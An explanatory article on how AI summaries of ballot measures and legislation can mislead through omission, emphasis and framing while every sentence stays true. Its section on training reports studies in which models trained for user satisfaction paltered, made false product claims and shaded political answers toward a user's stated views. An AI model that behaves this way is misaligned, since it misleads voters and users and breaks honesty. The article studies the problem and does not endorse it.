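# Misleading but literally true framing in AI summaries of ballot measures and legislation

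## Ballot measures, official summaries and the arrival of AI summaries

A ballot measure is a proposed law or constitutional change that voters accept or reject directly. Many American states and cities hold such votes. The proposal often runs to several pages of legal text, and few voters read it. Instead, voters read a short official description or a voter guide, and in 2026 some asked a chatbot. An AI summary is a short account of a measure, bill or policy dispute written by a large language model. Every sentence in it can be true and the summary can still sway readers toward one side through what it includes, what it leaves out, what it puts first and which words it uses.

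### The measure and its short text

In a citizen initiative, supporters draft a law and collect enough voter signatures to put it on the ballot. In a legislative referral, the legislature sends its own proposal to the voters, as nearly every state requires for changes to its constitution. In a veto referendum, opponents of a newly passed law collect signatures so that voters can strike it down. The choices on California's veto referendums used to be confusing because people had to vote "No" to repeal the law and "Yes" to uphold it. A 2023 state law replaced those words with "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law", according to *Ballot title*, an entry in Ballotpedia, a nonprofit online encyclopedia of American politics.

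The full text of a measure is the wording that becomes law if the measure passes. The ballot title is the short official description on the ballot or the petition. Some states divide this description into parts, and the term "ballot title" can cover all of them. Utah, for example, has since 2022 allowed 25 words for a title and 125 for a summary. A voter guide is a booklet or website that explains the measure at greater length. California's official guide prints the title and summary, an analysis by the legislature's nonpartisan budget office, arguments from both sides and the full text. Newspapers and civic groups also publish their own guides.

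A state official or board usually writes a ballot measure's title, though in a few states the sponsors draft it. Its first readers are often the people whom campaigners ask for signatures, because in 17 of the 24 states that Ballotpedia lists, a petition can't circulate until the title is written. Waiting for a title can reduce the time for collecting signatures. Missouri once barred veto referendum campaigns from collecting them until the state had certified a title, which could take up to 51 of the 90 days available and leave 39 for signatures. The state's supreme court struck down that rule in 2022.

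The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff, says that most voters never read more of an initiative than its title and summary. Ballotpedia quotes the statement without survey figures, so it is best to treat it as expert judgment. The claim is plausible because a voter may face a dozen measures at once, along with every contest for office, and the title is the only description that every voter has in front of them when they mark the ballot.

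Even short ballot language can be hard to read. Ballotpedia's *2025 statewide ballot measures written at the highest reading level* scored the ballot language of all 30 statewide measures that year, in nine states. The average was grade 21, which corresponds to 21 years of education, or a doctorate, and was the highest since Ballotpedia began counting in 2017. The average was 16 in 2024 and 19 in 2023. In 2025, citizen initiatives averaged 26 and legislative referrals 20. The hardest title, for a Louisiana amendment on taxes and budgets, scored 39. Titles averaged 52 words and ranged from 13 words for a Texas amendment on noncitizen voting to 298 for an Ohio bond measure.

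These numbers need some care, because the Flesch-Kincaid formula behind them uses only two quantities:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A 52-word title written as a single sentence, with an average of 1.6 syllables per word, scores at about grade 24. Splitting the same words into two sentences of 26 lowers the score to about 13, although the voter has just as much to understand. A good part of the doctorate-level average may come from packing a legal question into one sentence. Ballotpedia cautions that the scores reflect the structure of the language and not the difficulty of the ideas. The scores don't measure fairness either, since a title at an eighth-grade level can favor one side as easily as a title at grade 26. They do explain why a voter might want a person or an AI tool to put the question in plainer words.

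### How a language model writes a summary

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of writing by adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next. Further training steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful. The model writes a summary one token at a time, and each token depends on the request and on everything before it. If the user pastes in the measure, or the product fetches it, the model can draw on the full text. If the product runs a web search instead, the model works from the pages it finds, which may include news stories, official guides and the campaigns' own websites. With neither, it relies on what it retained from training about the measure or similar older ones. If sponsors drafted the measure after the training ended, the model may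 have retained nothing relevant. Many chatbots combine these sources in one answer, and a reader cannot always tell which of them supplied a given sentence. A summary has to leave out most of the source material, and nothing in the process guarantees that what remains treats both sides alike.

### Who reads AI summaries

California put 14 propositions to its voters in November 2026. David Brancaccio, a correspondent for the public radio business program Marketplace, tried three chatbots on his own California ballot for *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), by Maham Javaid, describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through the races on his ballot with ChatGPT. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots for contests low on the ballot that get little news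 coverage. Johnson and most of the others in the story were choosing between candidates, but voters deciding on an obscure measure have similarly little coverage to rely on.

It is harder to tell how many people do this. About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by NPR. That is roughly one adult in five, but the figure covers searches for all kinds of information, so it doesn't show how many people have asked about a ballot measure. It also doesn't include people who never open a chatbot but see AI summaries elsewhere. Google and other search engines now place an AI-written answer above their links, so someone who searches for a proposition by number may read an AI summary without asking for one.

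Lawmakers and their staff also read and write summaries, because there are far more bills than anyone can read. The Washington Examiner quotes one person's estimate that about two-thirds of the Capitol Hill staffers they had worked with used ChatGPT daily. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI, told the Examiner that staffers use such tools to summarize reports and turn legislative text into talking points. Both accounts are anecdotal. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a summary of an amendment by Representative Anna Paulina Luna reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it, and that Luna said afterwards that "most staff" use AI.

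Commercial bill trackers, which sell news and data about legislation, were early to adopt AI summaries. In January 2024, Politico announced AI-written bill summaries for subscribers to its Pro service. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research office within the Library of Congress, looked at some examples. Robert Newlen, then its interim director, told FedScoop that they "did not pass the test".

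### The Congressional Research Service test

CRS had its own reasons to be interested in a machine that could write acceptable summaries. A 1970 law requires it to summarize the bills that reach the floor of either chamber, and it produced about 6,500 bill summaries in fiscal year 2024, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress. It also had a large backlog, mostly of bills that never reach the floor.

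On June 25, 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that over two years the service had tried using six AI models to summarize about 1,000 bills, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards, FedScoop reported. Legis1, a company that sells legislative news and data, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, which would mean fewer than 90 met the standards. That is an average of about three summaries per bill, so it seems that CRS did not run every model on every bill.

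The standards in both accounts were accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Neither account names the six models. Both mention ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot, but those are the tools that CRS plans to compare in fiscal year 2027, so the 3% can't be attributed to them. Because the test ran for two years before June 2026, some of the models must have been well out of date by the time Donfried testified. The result is therefore poor evidence of what the best models can do now.

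CRS probably checked for slant in some form, since objectivity was one of the four standards and Donfried listed "bias and distortions" among the risks of AI. But the published accounts give a single pass rate for all four standards together, so the 3% failure rate can't be used to measure slant. Nearly all the failures may have been plain errors about what the bill does, or hundreds may have been summaries that had the facts right but leaned to one side. The accounts also don't explain how reviewers decided that a summary was objective.

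That last gap matters because the meaning of "objectivity" has been disputed at CRS. In 2004, CRS managers told staff to adopt "neutrality" when they spoke in public. According to First Branch Forecast, staff objected that this meant they should "take no positions and reach no conclusions". The newsletter argues that CRS reports became more descriptive and less analytical under such pressure. A reviewer who thinks objectivity means drawing no conclusions would pass a summary that draws none, even if its choice of facts is lopsided, while a reviewer who looks for balance between the two sides might fail it.

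The hearing dealt mostly with accuracy. Representative Stephanie Bice asked whether the models could summarize a bill accurately, and Donfried told another member that she was not confident in the accuracy of AI analysis, according to excerpts from the Committee on House Administration. Representative Morgan Griffith raised a concern about partisan answers from chatbots. For now, CRS is considering AI for smaller tasks, such as identifying bills headed for the floor so that analysts can start with those.

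### What an accuracy check lets through

Almost all discussion of these tools has the same emphasis on factual error. When the Library of Congress experimented with automatic bill summaries in 2023 and 2024, a Committee on House Administration progress report gave the aim as "quality and accuracy". Newlen, by then acting Librarian of Congress, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that CRS could not tolerate a single hallucination (a false statement that a model makes up), as Wilson (2026) recalled in written testimony later that month. Shortly before the midterms, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. These faults are serious, and they are also the easiest to demonstrate, since anyone can compare a wrong polling date with the right one.

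Some people look for bias as well as false statements. OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias, and researchers have begun to measure slant in AI summaries directly. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select points that reinforce the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much.

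The Ohio measure with the 298-word title in 2025 let the state borrow up to $2.5 billion through general obligation bonds, which the state pledges to repay, to help local governments pay for public infrastructure. Suppose one chatbot shortens the title to "Issue 2 would help local communities improve their public infrastructure", and another to "Issue 2 would let the state take on up to $2.5 billion in new debt". Both sentences are true, so a fact-checker who compares them with the text of the measure will find nothing to correct. But a voter who reads only the first won't learn about the borrowing, and one who reads only the second won't learn what the money is for.

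## How a true statement can mislead

Each of the two short versions of Ohio's Issue 2 left out one fact. A longer measure gives the writer of a summary far more room to choose. Consider an invented city measure with six provisions:

1. It raises the sales tax from 8.0% to 8.5% for ten years.
2. It spends the new money on shelter beds and street cleaning.
3. It lets the city council move up to 30% of that money to other uses.
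4. It exempts groceries from the sales tax.
5. It creates an oversight committee that can report on the spending but can't veto it.
6. It repeals a levy on large businesses that brings in $15 million a year.

These two summaries of the same measure are both true. Summary A reads, "The measure would pay for shelter beds and street cleaning, exempt groceries from the sales tax and create an oversight committee." Summary B reads, "The measure would raise the sales tax from 8.0% to 8.5% for ten years, let the council move up to 30% of the money to other uses and repeal a $15 million yearly levy on large businesses."

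Someone who reads only Summary A will probably think, wrongly, that no tax goes up, since the only tax it mentions is one that groceries are exempt from. They may also wrongly assume that all the money has to go to shelters and streets, and that the committee can stop the council from spending it on anything else. They also have no reason to suspect that large businesses will stop paying $15 million a year.

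Someone who reads only Summary B learns what the measure costs but not what the money would pay for. They could easily conclude that food will cost more, that nobody will watch the spending and that the council can spend the money however it likes. In fact, groceries are exempt, a committee reports on the spending and at least 70% of the money must go to shelter beds and street cleaning.

### What a writer says and what a reader infers

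None of these false beliefs appears in either summary, so readers must be supplying them. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) explained how, by separating what a speaker says, which stays close to the ordinary meaning of the words, from what the speaker implies. In one example, a man asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and another replies that the friend likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been to prison, but the listener will suspect that the friend might be tempted by a bank's money. Grice called this kind of unstated suggestion an implicature.

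Listeners find implicatures by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful. Grice divided this expectation into four groups of maxims. Speakers follow the maxims of quantity by giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. They follow quality by not saying what they believe to be false or lack good evidence for. They follow relation by being relevant, and manner by being clear, brief and orderly. People break these maxims all the time, often openly, and a listener who notices will look for what the speaker meant by it. But Grice wrote that someone who breaks a maxim quietly may be "liable to mislead".

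Summary A is true, so it satisfies Grice's maxim of quality, but it violates his maxim of quantity by leaving out the tax increase. People who ask for a summary expect the measure's most important points, so they treat the omission as evidence that the measure doesn't raise taxes. Mentioning the grocery tax exemption makes this worse. Grice noted that listeners may look for a particular point in surplus information, and a reader who sees the exemption among only three items will think it's one of the main things the measure does.

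John Stuart Mill had described the inference from silence a century earlier, in a passage that *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes. Someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker didn't see them all, because a speaker who had seen them all would probably have said so. Mill added that the inference works only if the speaker must have known whether those were all the children. A voter who pastes a whole measure into a chatbot has good reason to think a similar condition holds, since the model has the full text. The voter should infer much less from what the summary leaves out if the chatbot found only a news story about the measure.

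Grice also allowed speakers to opt out of a maxim by making it plain that they won't meet it. A summary could do this with a line such as "This covers only how the money would be spent". If Summary A opened with that line, it would still omit the tax, but a careful reader would know to look for it.

### Lies, half-truths and paltering

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that they believe it. Under this definition, an honest mistake isn't a lie, and neither is a truthful statement meant to deceive. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but it misleads John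 because she had a date with Valentino the night before.

Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters. Jennifer Saul, a philosopher of language, observes in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* that many people find it natural to think misleading is morally better than lying, while others think this preference is deeply misguided. She argues that misleading isn't better in general. As Webber (2023) reports her argument, lying and misleading can share the same intention and outcome, and they need not differ much even in their means. A few philosophers go further and count Mary's answer as a lie, because she deliberately implied something false.

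Webber adds that some settings may change the comparison, such as a courtroom where a witness has sworn to tell the whole truth. Anyone who offers to summarize a measure has a similar but weaker obligation, because they have offered to cover its main points. "I never said there was no tax" is therefore a poor defense of Summary A.

*Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits important details that would significantly change its meaning. Its example is the claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an electronic census. Readers may think they have to buy one, but the government will provide them.

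Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. Psychologists and negotiation researchers have studied it as a tactic separate from lying and silence. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a used car that twice failed to start. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. A seller who answers "This car has never had problems" is lying. A seller who answers that the car drives smoothly and started last week in freezing weather is paltering. If the buyer never asks but remarks that the car must have had no trouble, a seller who keeps quiet deceives by omission. Summary A would be an omission if it only left out the tax increase. It is closer to paltering because it also includes a true statement about a tax exemption that misleads the reader.

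Logicians have a compact way to write this down. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviewed attempts to define dishonesty formally and judged one definition of lying, by Sakama and colleagues, to be complete:

C<sub>ij</sub> p ∧ B<sub>i</sub> ¬p ∧ I<sub>i</sub> B<sub>j</sub> p

Speaker *i* communicates *p* to listener *j*, believes that *p* is false and intends *j* to believe *p*. Paltering needs a second proposition, *q*, which the speaker believes:

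C<sub>ij</sub> q ∧ B<sub>i</sub> q ∧ B<sub>i</sub> ¬p ∧ I<sub>i</sub> B<sub>j</sub> p

If a campaigner wrote Summary A to deceive, *q* would be the true statement "groceries are exempt" and *p* would be the false conclusion "no tax goes up". A fact-checker can test *q*, but the summary never states *p*.

### How well true statements deceive

Rogers and colleagues measured how well paltering works in a face-to-face negotiation. Each of 80 students played the owner of land worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, who was secretly working with the researchers, planned to develop it commercially. The researchers told the students to ask about the buyer's plans. Some buyers admitted the plan, some lied and said they would build homes, and the rest paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

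Among sellers who heard the truth, 92% believed afterwards that the buyer planned commercial development. Only 8% of those who heard the palter believed it, and 3% of those who heard the lie, a difference small enough to be chance. On average, sellers who knew the truth wanted at least $53.6 million for the land, while those who heard the palter would accept $46.5 million and those who heard the lie $45.2 million. These averages are rough because each group had fewer than 30 sellers, and a property deal differs from a vote. But the gap between truth and deception is large, and the palter, though literally true, harmed sellers almost as much as the lie did.

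People who palter also judge themselves more leniently than the people they mislead do. In an online experiment with 258 people, half imagined that they had sold a car by paltering, and half imagined that they had bought the car and later learned of the paltering. On a seven-point scale, the sellers rated their own conduct at 3.4 for ethics, and the buyers rated it at 2.5. In separate live online negotiations, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their counterparts rated it at 2.8. So a writer who believes a summary is fair because every line is true isn't a good judge of whether it misleads.

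In a further experiment, people rated their conduct as a seller less ethical when they imagined paltering in reply to a direct question (2.7) than when they imagined volunteering the palter (3.4). A voter who asks a chatbot what a measure does has asked a direct question and, by this standard, is owed a straighter account than someone who happens to see a campaign leaflet.

One of the paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which Gino denies. In the Many Co-Authors project, Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for each joint study. *Living #49*, the project's entry for this paper, records that three of the other four authors said Gino helped to collect data only for a preliminary survey of 184 executives. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, didn't know. The survey's finding that 52% of the executives paltered in some or most of their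 negotiations therefore deserves more caution than the experiments do.

### Errors, unsupported claims and simplifications

A misleading truth is easy to confuse with other faults and with ordinary shortening, which isn't a fault. The city measure shows the differences. In the second row, the statement about the shelters is assumed to happen to be true.

| Summary of the city measure | Is it true? | Does the text support it? | What it is |
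|---|---|---|---|
| "It raises the sales tax to 9.5%." | No | No | An invented fact |
| "It helps a city whose shelters are full most nights." | Yes | No | Unfaithful to the source |
| Summary A | Yes | Yes | A misleading truth |
| "It raises the sales tax by half a percentage point for ten years to fund shelters and street cleaning, and ends a business levy." | Yes | Yes | A simplification |

The claim about full shelters could come from a news report or the model's training, and a reader may find it useful. But it isn't part of the measure, so a reader who takes it for official wording has been misinformed about its source. An unfaithful summary can also be false, for instance if a model fills a gap with a provision from a similar measure in another city.

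The simplification in the last row leaves out the grocery exemption, the committee and the 30% rule. That is acceptable if none of these omissions is material. An omission is material if the missing fact could change how a reasonable reader understands the measure or votes on it. Someone could fairly object that the 30% rule is material. The current tax rate, which the sentence also leaves out, would be material only to a voter who needed it to compare the city with its neighbors. Every summary simplifies, so the amount of text left out is not a good guide to whether the omissions are material.

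Researchers have tested language models mostly for fabrication. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways models mislead into fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, meaning technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication. The paper also examines 50 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. All 50 test for fabrication and nine test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, but none makes it the main subject.

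A stricter logical test won't solve this problem. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), proposes that a fact-checker's justification should count as sound only if the evidence entails it, meaning that the justification must be true whenever the evidence is. This test would catch the invented tax rate and the claim about full shelters, but Summaries A and B both pass it. If a text entails each of six statements, it also entails any selection of them. Six provisions allow 63 different selections, ranging from a single provision to all six, and every one is sound. A soundness test therefore can't distinguish the most complete summary of the city measure from one that mentions only the groceries.

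Looking for contradictions doesn't help either. Summary A doesn't contradict the sentence "The sales tax on other goods would go up"; it only leaves that fact out. Singamsetty and colleagues built a half-truth detector that relies on the same property, because the evidence that exposes a half-truth often neither supports nor contradicts the claim. To find the fault, someone has to ask what a reader would conclude and which missing facts would have changed that conclusion.

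### Training a model to please

People who palter usually have a purpose, but a language model could produce the same kind of text because of how its developer trained it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) investigated this possibility. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The study compared two small models from Meta's Llama family before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers people rate highly. In this case, the training rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

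In the main test, the model played a shop assistant in 1,200 scenarios. It had information about each product's features, while the customer could see only the prices. One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before the training, the model correctly picked a machine for $302. Afterwards it recommended one for $268 as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement", although its information didn't specify what filter that machine had. The word "may" keeps the sentence true, but the customer could well end up buying a vacuum cleaner without a HEPA filter.

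A model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, counted the palters. In the shopping test, they rose by 57.8% after the training. They rose by 7.9% in a broader set of scenarios where the model acted as various kinds of adviser, and by 4.1% on political prompts. The researchers also estimated how much each fault hurt customers, using a regression that held the other faults fixed. A palter lowered the value of a customer's choice by 0.49 on the study's scale before the training and by 0.89 afterwards, which made paltering the most harmful of the four faults they counted. The harm from unverified claims hardly changed, going from 0.58 to 0.53.

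Plain falsehoods also increased after the training, so these results don't show that it pushed the model from lies towards misleading truths. When a product lacked the feature that the customer wanted, the newer of the two Llama models claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% afterwards. The models were small and are now old, and a shop assistant has an obvious reason to oversell. The political result is the most relevant to ballot measures, but it's also the smallest, and the prompts behind it mostly concerned political opinions and didn't ask for summaries of a text.

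A user's politics can affect how often a model's answers contain paltering. In a separate test of larger models, the share of such answers from Llama-3.3-70b rose from 0% to 19% when the researchers added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political prompts.

The study is relevant here mainly because it shows that rewarding customer satisfaction can be enough to produce misleading text, even when nobody plans to deceive. The same thing could happen if a company trained a summarizer on readers' ratings and readers preferred something short and pleasant like Summary A, because readers can't mark a summary down for omitting a tax increase they don't know about.

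### Defining the fault by its effect on readers

Whether such a text is deceptive depends on whether deception requires intent. According to Heidenreich, most philosophers think it does, though Jonathan Adler disagrees. On the majority view, Summary A would be deceptive if a campaign had written it but only accidentally misleading if a chatbot had, even though the words and the voter's mistake were identical. Liang and colleagues try to keep a role for intent by treating the outcomes that a model prioritizes as its "effective intent". That may be reasonable, but anyone auditing a summary would then have to settle a hard question about the model's internals before judging the text.

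Following earlier work by Park and colleagues, Shi and colleagues define deception without reference to intent, as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them. Why the model produces such outputs is then a separate empirical question. This approach leads to a workable definition for AI summaries. A summary is misleading but literally true if the source supports every statement in it, yet a reasonable reader relying on it would probably form a false belief about the measure or miss a material fact, and another summary of about the same length would have avoided the problem. It's also slanted if the mistakes it causes favor one side. A summary of the city measure that left out both the tax increase and the shelter beds could badly mislead readers without helping either campaign much.

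Judging a text without considering intent treats a careless writer and a propagandist alike, but blame is a separate question. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, offers negligence as a useful category for assigning it. Saul imagines a health official who truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling and doesn't consider that a shortage of tests could explain the drop. The official isn't trying to deceive anyone but has been negligent, because someone in that job ought to think about how the public will interpret the figure. A company or election office that publishes AI summaries without checking what voters take from them is in a similar position. Saul also distinguishes misuse by third parties, as when a campaign quotes only the half of a careful summary that suits it and is therefore the one at fault.

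Careless readers are a bigger difficulty. Some people will misread anything, so a definition that counted every misreading would make every summary misleading. The word "probably" helps exclude these misreadings, but a comparison with readers of the full measure helps more. If just as many people believe that the committee has a veto after reading the full measure, the summary didn't cause the mistake. It very likely did if the error is common only among those who read Summary A.

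The reasonable reader is harder to define. Someone who follows the city budget will wonder where the money for shelter beds comes from, and a newcomer may not. Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a ballot title is misleading. Asking people for their general impression doesn't resolve it. Liang and colleagues had ten people judge whether each of 30 AI answers contained paltering, and their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model judge matched the majority verdict 70% of the time. It matched every time on the answers where at least 80% of the people agreed, so some cases do seem clear. Readers could instead answer factual questions, such as whether the sales tax would go up, and their answers could be checked against the measure.

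Some conclusions can't be checked against the measure's text. A person who reads Summary B may decide that shoppers will pay what large businesses used to pay. Supporters would call that false, because the measure sets aside most of the new money for shelters and streets. Opponents would reply that the city loses $15 million a year from businesses and collects more from shoppers, so the description is fair. The definition should cover only beliefs that the text can show to be wrong, such as the belief that groceries will be taxed.

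## Framing and how far it moves readers and voters

A summary can also move votes without leaving anyone with a false belief. California's Proposition 39 of 2026 would require voters to show identification. An early description mentioned "additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements". Lucas (2026), in the conservative Daily Signal article *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, reports that the state's attorney general later described the measure as one that "prohibits citizens from voting" if they don't show an official ID. Readers of either version learn that voters would need identification, but the requirement sounds like paperwork in the first version and a ban in the second.

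Framing means presenting a matter so that some considerations stand out and others recede. Researchers usually distinguish equivalence framing, which changes only the wording, from emphasis framing, which also changes the facts or considerations presented.

### The same fact in different words

Equivalence framing means describing a fact in logically equivalent ways that prompt different reactions. The standard example comes from a 1981 paper in *Science* by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read about the lives each program would save, and another read about the deaths.

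| Wording | The certain program | The gamble | Chose the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

The two rows describe the same programs, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (1/3 × 600). The change in wording therefore gave people no reason to choose differently, yet support for the certain program fell by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the drop to people avoiding risk when they think about gains and accepting it when they think about losses.

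Two framings are strictly equivalent less often than they seem to be. The statement that 200 people are saved doesn't mention the other 400, so some students may have read it as "at least 200". If so, part of the effect came from what the wording implied.

The way a ballot measure describes a tax increase can change how many people support it. Rossier (2021) gave 502 American adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, one of two versions of a measure to raise a tax for public schools. Support was 60% when the text called the increase "one cent per dollar" and a third when it called it "a 22 percent increase". The figures appear in *Ballot measures* (2022), a research round-up for reporters from The Journalist's Resource.

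Both descriptions can be true of the same tax if the old rate was about 4.5 cents. But a voter who doesn't know the old rate can't convert one into the other, so each version gives information the other lacks. The same problem arises with the invented city measure, which would raise the sales tax from 8.0% to 8.5%, an increase of half a percentage point, or about 6%.

Rossier also tested wording on a question about public support for religion, but the results were inconclusive. People who voted regularly were no more resistant to the wording than people who didn't.

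### Different facts about the same measure

Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the most widely used definition in 1993. He wrote that framing means selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it.

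*Framing Theory* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, gives a simple example. When a survey question about letting a hate group hold a rally began by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85% of people were in favor, compared with 45% when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. Free speech matters and such rallies can turn violent, so neither opening is false.

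AI summaries mostly raise problems of emphasis. A 100-word summary of a long measure might contain two or three figures that the writer could express in another form, but every sentence reflects a choice about what to include. Equivalence framing is also easier to fix than emphasis. A summary can give a tax increase both in cents and as a percentage, but it doesn't have room for every provision.

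It is also harder to say when an emphasis effect is a fault. People who switch programs in the disease problem are reacting only to the wording, which is hard to defend, but a voter who turns against a measure after reading about a tax increase may be reasoning well. So when an experiment finds that mentioning a fact moves support by ten points, that result alone doesn't establish which version was misleading, because the fact may simply be one that voters care about.

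### How emphasis changes an opinion

Chong and Druckman use a simple model in which a person's opinion is a weighted sum:

opinion = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>3</sub>v<sub>3</sub> + …

Each *v* is how good or bad the person thinks one aspect of the measure is, and each *w* is how much that aspect counts in the decision. Suppose a voter has read the whole city measure and rates the shelter beds and clean streets at +4, the higher sales tax at −3 and the end of the business levy at −3. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 2.0 − 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.5, and the voter supports the measure. The voter then reads Summary B, which mentions only the drawbacks. The voter's beliefs about the measure stay the same, but the weights shift to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The total becomes 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the voter opposes the measure.

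A summary can change how much weight a reader gives a consideration in two ways. It can make the consideration more accessible, meaning that it comes to mind more easily because the reader has just seen it. It can also make the consideration seem more applicable, meaning more relevant to the decision. A voter may know that businesses pay the levy and still not connect it with homelessness until a summary mentions the two together.

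A summary can also change what readers believe, either by supplying a fact or by leaving them to guess it. This adds an aspect to the sum or removes one, so framing here overlaps with the misleading omissions in Summary A. The ballot experiments suggest that these changes in belief can be very large.

### Ballot wording in survey experiments

In 2016, Pennsylvania's legislature proposed raising the retirement age for judges from 70 to 75. The question planned for the May primary gave both ages. The November question asked only whether judges should have to retire at 75, so a voter who didn't know about the existing limit could easily think the amendment would create one. The Franklin & Marshall College Poll tested both wordings, and a third in everyday language, on the state's registered voters. Support was 64% for the November wording, 45% for the May wording and 37% for the everyday version.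 The amendment passed with about 51%.

An even larger effect appeared in California that year. Proposition 227, which voters had passed in 1998, required schools to move most English learners into English-only classes after one year. Proposition 58 repealed that rule in 2016, but its ballot label didn't mention the repeal. The label began with "English proficiency" and listed several things the measure would preserve, require or authorize.

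In *Politics and the English Language in California*, Citrin, Levy and Wong divided about 1,800 registered voters into three groups that September. Among those who read the official label, 68% said they would vote for the measure. Among those who instead read that it would repeal part of Proposition 227 and let students take some classes in their native language throughout high school, 30% did. A third group read a similar description with one argument from each side, and 38% supported it. White and Latino support was about equal under the label (70% and 68%), but was 25% and 41% respectively when people read about the repeal without arguments. In November, the measure won with 74% of the vote.

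Citrin and colleagues attribute much of this to the first two words of the label, since nearly everyone wants children to learn English. Their experiment can't confirm that, because the description of the repeal also gave the measure's name, including "English Proficiency". The description isn't a neutral baseline either, because it stressed native-language classes through high school, an option that only 16% to 22% of Californians preferred in the same series of polls. The 38-point gap therefore measures the difference in support between two selections of facts, and support under a fair description could lie somewhere between the two results.

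In June, the researchers had also tested arguments alone. They told 2,056 voters about the proposed repeal, then gave each voter one argument for it and one against, based on either jobs or culture. Support for repeal ranged from 20.5% to 33.5%, depending on the pair. The choice of arguments moved opinion by at most 13 points, about a third as much as the choice between the label and the description of the repeal.

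Loaded titles have moderate effects. Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann of Utah State University showed 828 people a ballot question on banning same-sex marriage. About 39% voted for the ban when it was titled "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with slightly more than 50% when it was titled "Protect Marriage". *State ballot questions and the power of wording*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that the title mainly affected whether people voted on the question at all. Few switched sides, and the title had little or no effect on people with a college education.

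Other experiments tested wording that reminds voters of current policy. Many people prefer to leave things as they are, so such a reminder might help the "No" side. *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, by Barber, Gordon and colleagues, varied the wording of five policies on the rights of minority groups. The changes moved the vote by 5 to 8 points, and the least informed people moved most. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates*, by Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023), surveyed about 3,000 people in 2020 and 6,000 in 2022 on issues such as health care, gun background checks and marijuana. Mentioning the status quo probably explained some of the gap between issue polls and ballot results, but it didn't always move people in the direction the researchers had predicted.

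When a measure has several provisions, voters may like some and dislike others but have only one vote. *All or Nothing* (2026) used real measures from the 2022 elections and found a negativity bias, meaning that the provisions people disliked counted for more than the ones they liked. The bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarized issue. If the same applies to the city measure, leaving out the repeal of the business levy would help supporters more than leaving out the grocery exemption would hurt them, so omitting one point from each side wouldn't necessarily make a summary even-handed.

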